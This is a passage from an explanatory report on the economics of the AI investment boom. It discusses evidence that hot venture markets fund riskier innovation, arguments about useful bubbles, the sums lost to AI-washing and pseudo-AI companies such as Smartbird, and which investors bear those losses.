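### Why hot markets may be worth their failures

A high failure rate among start-ups doesn't prove that investors wasted their money, because periods that produce more failures can also produce more valuable successes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 US start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups funded in a fairly busy quarter for investment (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those funded in a fairly quiet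 one (the 25th percentile). But the start-ups from the busy quarter that eventually went public were worth about $54 million more on the day they did so. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

The combination of more failures and bigger successes suggests that investors were taking larger risks. Carelessness alone should have made the successes smaller. Newcomers can't explain the whole pattern, because many of the same investors changed what they funded between quiet and busy periods.

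Start-ups funded in busy periods may be riskier because risky new technologies appear at those times. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but pension funds and endowments often decide how much to give private funds as a group, so a good year for buyout funds also brings money to venture capital. This extra money has little to do with new inventions, yet it was also associated with riskier start-ups. In *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf review other research on how booms change which companies get funded, regardless of the opportunities available.

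In a theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that more money makes investors bolder by lowering the risk that a start-up can't raise its next round. A company that needs three more rounds and has a 60% chance of raising each has only a 22% chance of raising all three. If the chance for each round rises to 90%, the chance of raising all three is 73%. Very novel technologies tend to need the most patience from investors, so they may need a hot market to get started.

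It is less clear whether the bigger successes make up for the extra failures. If 13 of every 100 start-ups from a quiet quarter go public at an average of $300 million, close to the figures Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give, they are worth $3.9 billion together. At $354 million each, about 11 of every 100 from a busy quarter would have to go public to match that total. Start-ups from busy quarters are less likely to go public, so fewer than 11 might do so. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced investors make money from such bets. Society could still gain if other companies learn from the new inventions.

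These findings justify investment in real experiments more than in pseudo-AI. A risky start-up has a small chance of succeeding like Google, where one venture firm's $12.5 million investment grew to $4 billion. A company whose workers secretly type in orders has no such chance unless it eventually builds the software. But investors who avoided every doubtful AI start-up would also miss some of the best ones. Another well-known venture firm passed up Google because it saw no need for a new search engine.

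### Useful bubbles

Some economists argue that bubbles fund things that society needs but cautious investors would not pay for. Railway manias in the 19th century ruined many shareholders but left railways behind. Telecoms investors overpaid for fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and internet companies later used it at low cost.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) applies a version of this argument to AI. Because AI can do work that people do, returns fall more slowly as machines are added than they would with ordinary equipment. Most of the gains go to owners of capital, who save more as they get richer, and their savings make further investment cheaper. High share prices can therefore move the economy to a state with much more capital, but the process can reverse if investors lose confidence before it gets there.

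AI equipment may leave less lasting value than railways did, because chips go out of date much sooner than tracks. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that investments could disappoint if the equipment doesn't last as long or is used less than companies expect. It still concludes that the AI boom is "not a pure bubble", because several of the main companies have real revenue and some of the shortages are physical.

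Companies can also build too much useful infrastructure. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each invests partly to take business from the others, which benefits the company but not society. In the model, AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. This over-investment would occur even if every company described its AI accurately.

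The argument that bubbles can be useful applies to pseudo-AI only if the company builds or buys something that lasts, such as servers. Very little remains if it spends the money on call-centre staff and advertising.

### How much is at stake?

The sums that went to known cases are small next to total AI investment.

| | Amount | Share of US AI investment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smartbird's AI fundraising by June 2026 | $23m | 0.004% |
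| 33 renamed companies, if each raised as much as Smartbird | $750m | 0.1% |
| Nate, Joonko, Builder.ai, Presto and GenesisAI together | About $580m | 0.1% |
| US AI investment in 2026, as estimated by Goldman Sachs | $600bn | 100% |

The second row is only a guess, since nobody has published a total for the renamed companies. It is probably too high for the typical one, which had neither a famous name nor a 582% jump in its share price. A few with real data centres may have raised far more, but that money is not evidence of waste. Even $750 million is only about 11 hours of the country's AI spending. The table also compares several years of fundraising with one year of investment, so it overstates the relative size of the doubtful sums.

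Other estimates of AI spending would make these shares even smaller. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology companies alone spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and should roughly double that in 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

The indirect cost could be much larger because it applies to much more money. If misleading labels sent 1% of the $600 billion to projects worth half their cost, society would lose $3 billion, more than twice what all the companies in the middle two rows raised. The true share could be 0.1% or 5%. To estimate it, researchers would have to know what investors would have funded with accurate information and find the false claims that nobody has exposed. According to a CFA Institute report, AI washing is probably not widespread in the investment industry but is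 "almost impossible to quantify".

### Who loses the money?

Small investors who buy late are the clearest losers, although nobody seems to have added up what AI labels have cost them. GenesisAI raised an average of about $1,300 per investor, which most people could survive losing. The people who allegedly paid for fake AI trading signals over WhatsApp lost about $40,000 each, which could be a large part of someone's savings. Economists would call much of that loss a transfer, but it still hurts the people who lost the money.

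Buyers of Smartbird's new shares had lost about $9 million by October 2026. Those who bought from other shareholders during the two jumps probably lost more in total, because they bought far more shares. Both groups may include professional traders, so small investors may not have borne all of the losses. Individuals probably bear a larger part of such losses in China, where they do much of the trading.

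Professional investors can lose more dollars but usually suffer less. A venture fund that puts 2% of its money into a fake AI company loses at most that 2%, and it expects many of its investments to fail anyway. The pension savers and university endowments behind the fund each bear a very small part of the loss. But someone who puts half their savings into a single AI share loses 43% of their savings if the share falls by 86%, as Smartbird's did from $17.

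Others lose money without having invested, such as the taxpayers who fund China's innovation subsidies and the unpaid suppliers of a bankrupt start-up. Wells warns that if the large, genuine AI investments fail, losses could spread through pension funds, mutual funds and insurance companies to people who never chose to buy AI shares.
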